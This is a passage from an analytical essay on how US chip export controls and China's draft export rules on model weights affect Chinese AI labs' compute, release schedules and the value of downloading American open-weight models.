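How much a downloaded model helps under tighter controls depends on the lab's plans. A round of reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens with V4-Pro takes about 136,000 H100-hours, less than 2 percent of the reduced budget, so losing chips barely affects a lab with modest aims. Repeating what Cursor added to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2.5 takes about 31 million H100-hours, which is 3.5 years of the lab's reduced final-run budget, up from 1.8 years before the cut. For a lab with that plan, the download saves compute equal to a larger share of a year's budget than before, but the finished product arrives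 later or is worse.

### Delays since the November rule

Data centers already serving restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so most of the rule's effects are still to come, but suppliers are already reacting. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

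The table lists events separately from expectations. The Reuters story covers Z.ai and Moonshot. One Hindustan Times article reports the statements by Tencent and Alibaba, and another covers DeepSeek.

| Developer | What has happened | What is expected | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, planned for November, had not come out by November 26 | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later | One anonymous source |
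| Moonshot | It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia | 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, if it loses all overseas computing | One anonymous source, describing the company's internal view |
| Tencent | No delay reported | Slower training of its Hunyuan models, and later updates | Its president, Martin Lau |
| Alibaba | No delay reported | A possibly worse computing shortage over the next two years | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu |
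| DeepSeek | Since mid-November, it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read | No forecast | |

Only Z.ai has missed a date for a new base model, and the chip rule probably didn't cause the delay. The planned date comes from anonymous sources, one of whom blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation and mentioned the chip rule only as a reason for further delay. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the Reuters story it cites doesn't go that far. On November 23, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. So a lab can keep releasing products for a while without a new base model.

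Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. The anonymous source expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, about six months later than Moonshot's usual release interval would suggest. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. In between, in January 2026, it released K2.5, which it made by training K2 further. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, the gap between entirely new base models would still be about a year, but developers would go without an intermediate release like K2.5.

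DeepSeek's chatbot limits are public, but the explanation that it was moving chips to training comes from people familiar with the company. Shortages also began before the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July and limited usage in October.

### Six months of compute and nine months of capability

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule adds about six months to the American lead in compute, counting only large clusters. A three-month delay, for example, would mean that Chinese firms reach in June the computing power they would otherwise have had in March.

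The length of the delay depends most on how much of China's rented compute the rule stops, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each additional 10 percent of rented compute stopped adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented compute, or a little more, to cause a six-month delay.

Months of delay can be turned back into chips. China's AI computing power grew by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, a factor of 2.46. If it keeps growing at that rate, a country that is six months behind schedule has

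1 ÷ √2.46 = 0.64

of the computing power it would otherwise have had, so it has lost a little over a third. The growth figure covers all of China's AI computing, not just large clusters, so this is rough. For the illustrative lab, losing that share would leave about 11 million hours for final runs, and the 10-million-hour base would equal about 90 percent of them. Losing half its chips is therefore a somewhat harsher case than ChinaTalk's estimate implies for the average lab, but it may be realistic for one that rents as heavily as Moonshot.

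ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute, because followers can copy methods, distil stronger models or steal weights. Tom's Hardware nevertheless suggests that Chinese models, which were three to six months behind in September, could fall up to nine months behind if curbs on distillation slow Chinese labs further. It gives no method for the nine-month figure, which is best treated as a guess that the gap will widen. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term but gives no number.

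### When American releases would start to matter

A wider gap to closed models doesn't by itself make American open models more useful to a Chinese lab. On Raschka's scale, Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. If American companies keep publishing open models that improve as fast as the frontier, a two-month slip in Chinese releases would still leave the best Chinese open model ahead, and the net saving from an American one would stay near zero. The American model would be ahead only if Chinese releases slipped by more than three months.

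Beyond that point, the saving rises quickly. With effective compute doubling every 3.5 months, and K3 taking 9 to 19 million H100-hours to pretrain, a slip of s months gives

net saving ≈ (9 to 19 million) × (2^((s − 3) ÷ 3.5) − 1)

A slip of four months gives an estimate of 2 to 4 million H100-hours, and a slip of six months gives 7 to 15 million. Both estimates are rough because they treat the gap between finished models as a gap in pretraining.

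The delay matters only if it affects the best open model from any Chinese lab. If Moonshot is six months late but DeepSeek publishes V5 on time, a Chinese lab can still download V5. The comparison also differs for a company that has its own strong private model, since it can start from that.

American releases also have to continue. If Amazon publishes no successor to Ergo, Ergo will stay behind K3.1 Pro however late Kimi K4 arrives. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, so developers can't plan around them. It proposes that leading labs promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in exchange for protection from antitrust law. If Congress adopted the proposal while Chinese labs were falling behind, American releases could become much more valuable to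 constrained actors, though the institute's aim is to win over users of Chinese models.

### Stockpiles, H200s and weak enforcement

Chinese labs may lose less computing power than the rule's text suggests, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold stockpiles of Nvidia chips. These stockpiles help the companies that need help least, although Alibaba has also been one of the main publishers of open models.

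H200s are a larger reserve. Washington has allowed their sale to China since January, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) judged then that the cap on shipments would remain very large. The main obstacle is now Beijing, which has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong and could be let in gradually. Half a million H200s would add about a tenth to China's stock. If the shortage became severe enough, Beijing could ease it by letting them in, without any change in American policy.

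Labs can also look for chips elsewhere. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, according to The Business Times. A consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify that. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times consider it risky to arrange access through companies with no obvious ties to China, and doubt that labs can find clusters large enough for new models. A shortage of large clusters would matter more for pretraining than for further training, so a lab that can rent only small clusters has more reason to start from a downloaded base model.

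Enforcement is uncertain. A week after the Commerce Department issued the rule, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from President Trump, and ChinaTalk no longer assumes strict enforcement. The exemption for recommendation systems could also cover a lot of computing, since ByteDance probably rents most of the capacity at the two largest Malaysian sites. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that the exemption could be an enormous loophole if read broadly. Intermediaries also get around existing controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

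Other evidence suggests that the controls do limit Chinese developers' access to compute. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returned every application without a decision. Approval would have added about as much computing as China now rents in total. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs. Under its December 1 guidance, the Bureau will review existing arrangements case by case, so the decisions due by mid-February will be the first good test of who is right.

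### Pretraining on Chinese chips

If Chinese chips could pretrain large models reliably, controls on American chips would matter much less, and so would the computing time saved by downloading a model. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied vacancies at six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Their best guess was that the labs often run finished models on Chinese chips but rarely pretrain large models on them. They noted that some labs do use these chips to post-train large models or to train small ones. Z.ai, for instance, trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the companies' largest models.

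This evidence is indirect, because job postings show which skills a company wants but not how many chips it uses for each task. It also dates from June, and companies have since announced more ambitious plans. People familiar with DeepSeek say it has been training V5, its next flagship, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba's Wu has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

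Outsiders will learn more from V5 if DeepSeek publishes it and says how much of the pretraining ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. A finished model trained mostly on those chips would show that they can handle a frontier-scale run. It would also add a strong base model to those already public, which would lower the net saving from any American release. If DeepSeek has to go back to Nvidia chips for part of the run, the result will be weaker evidence of what Huawei's chips can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs.

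Even if everything works, Huawei's chips will be slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT a peak of 10^15 8-bit operations per second. That is about half the H100's peak, so a run of 20 million H100-hours would need 40 million hours on the 950DT at the same utilisation. With 20,000 of the chips, the run would take 83 days, which DeepSeek could tolerate. The 950DT's memory can supply 4 terabytes of data per second, about a fifth of the figure for Nvidia's coming Rubin chip. This lower bandwidth would make it harder to match competitors' utilisation as they move to newer chips.

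The supply of chips is a bigger constraint. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. It has installed many of these chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia that has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. Most forecasts of future output depend on two suppliers. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is expanding slowly because it struggles to obtain advanced chipmaking tools. CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

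SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the processors. It estimates that SMIC could make several million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do each chip's computing, in a year, or tens of millions if it gave them all its suitable capacity. Epoch AI regards chip manufacturing as the first of China's bottlenecks. This disagreement matters less in the short run, because extra dies are of little use for training until CXMT or foreign suppliers provide enough fast memory to go with them.

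UBS, a Swiss bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Chinese labs could still be badly short of computing power then, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall.

For the next year or so, domestic chips are more likely to help Chinese labs adapt existing base models than to replace the lost capacity for training new ones. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek have a head start because they have already worked with Huawei. Moonshot is only now planning to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

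### Beijing's draft controls on model weights

The supply of open models depends on whether developers are allowed to publish them, as well as on chips. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times).

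On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), includes 23 AI technologies. The ministries accepted comments until November 15.

The proposed license would cover a large model's weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold, since the most any had used was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models exceed the size threshold,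 and GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it with 1.6 trillion, but could still be covered if it ranks in the top ten.

The draft would restrict open models much less than its thresholds suggest. It excludes technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay outside the controls. New open releases would get automatic licenses, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that companies could proceed with a release once they register. Access through a website or programming interface would need no license, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

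Only part of this is in force. Exporters have had to register since October 16, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to assume the promised exceptions already apply. On November 20, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) called the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled.

So far, registration hasn't stopped publication. An account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval. Moonshot then published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, although it is well above the size threshold. According to ChinaTalk,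 labs even have a reason to hurry, because a model published before the final rule takes effect wouldn't be subject to it. This could increase releases in the short term.

Alibaba, by contrast, released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It is unclear whether the draft influenced this decision, since a company may also keep a model closed to earn more from it. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke sees the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop open releases later, even though it isn't doing so now. That seems right, because once every large release needs a license, the government can end automatic approval without a new law.

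### Washington's support for open models

The Trump administration is moving towards more American open models. The voluntary testing framework that the White House gave companies in August excludes them, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that a jump in their capabilities could bring them under review later. On November 24 a White House official told Reuters that the administration had a long-standing policy of "strong support" for open models, according to HeadTopics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

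Critics of the policy in the industry include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that increasingly capable open models could help people make biological weapons. But nothing suggests that a ban on publishing them is close, and with the Diffusion Rule gone, the government would have to write a new rule. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain points in the chain.

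US officials are more worried about Americans using Chinese models. They have considered making US companies disclose such use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but have not restricted it. A disclosure rule would not keep a Russian bank or an Iranian institute from downloading the same models. It could still affect them if Chinese developers earned less abroad and published less as a result.

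### What limits on releases would do

An American ban on open releases would do Chinese labs almost no harm today, because K3.1 Pro is ahead of Ergo. But if Chinese releases were later delayed by six months, the labs would have no American model to fall back on, and would lose the 7 to 15 million H100-hours that one might have saved. Russian and Iranian developers would also lose that fallback, but would continue to use Chinese models.

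A Chinese ban would affect foreign developers most. The draft covers technology that leaves China, so labs could presumably still share weights within the country, and the government could give them to a military program. Smaller Chinese labs might no longer be able to download weights publicly, but they could probably still get them. Russian developers could keep K3.1 Pro and everything else already published, so little would change for them at first. An American model that improved at the frontier's pace would overtake K3.1 Pro after about three months. From then on, each American release could save a Russian developer millions of H100-hours, because no newer Chinese model would compete with it. A Chinese ban would make American decisions about publishing models far more important to constrained actors outside China.

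Beijing might also choose who gets its models. The ministry promises extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, for purposes such as building AI capacity. A friendly government could then receive weights that the public could not download, so its net saving from an American release would stay low.

Developers in Russia and Iran would lose the most if the United States and China both stopped publishing models. The compute used to train leading models has roughly quadrupled each year. If that continued, pretraining a successor to Kimi K3 in mid-2027 would take about 36 to 76 million H100-hours. Sber may have used about 3 million for GigaChat 3 Ultra. Better methods would let Sber match K3 with less compute each year, but without new releases it would need enough chips to train a successor itself. Chinese labs would still have their own unpublished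 models.
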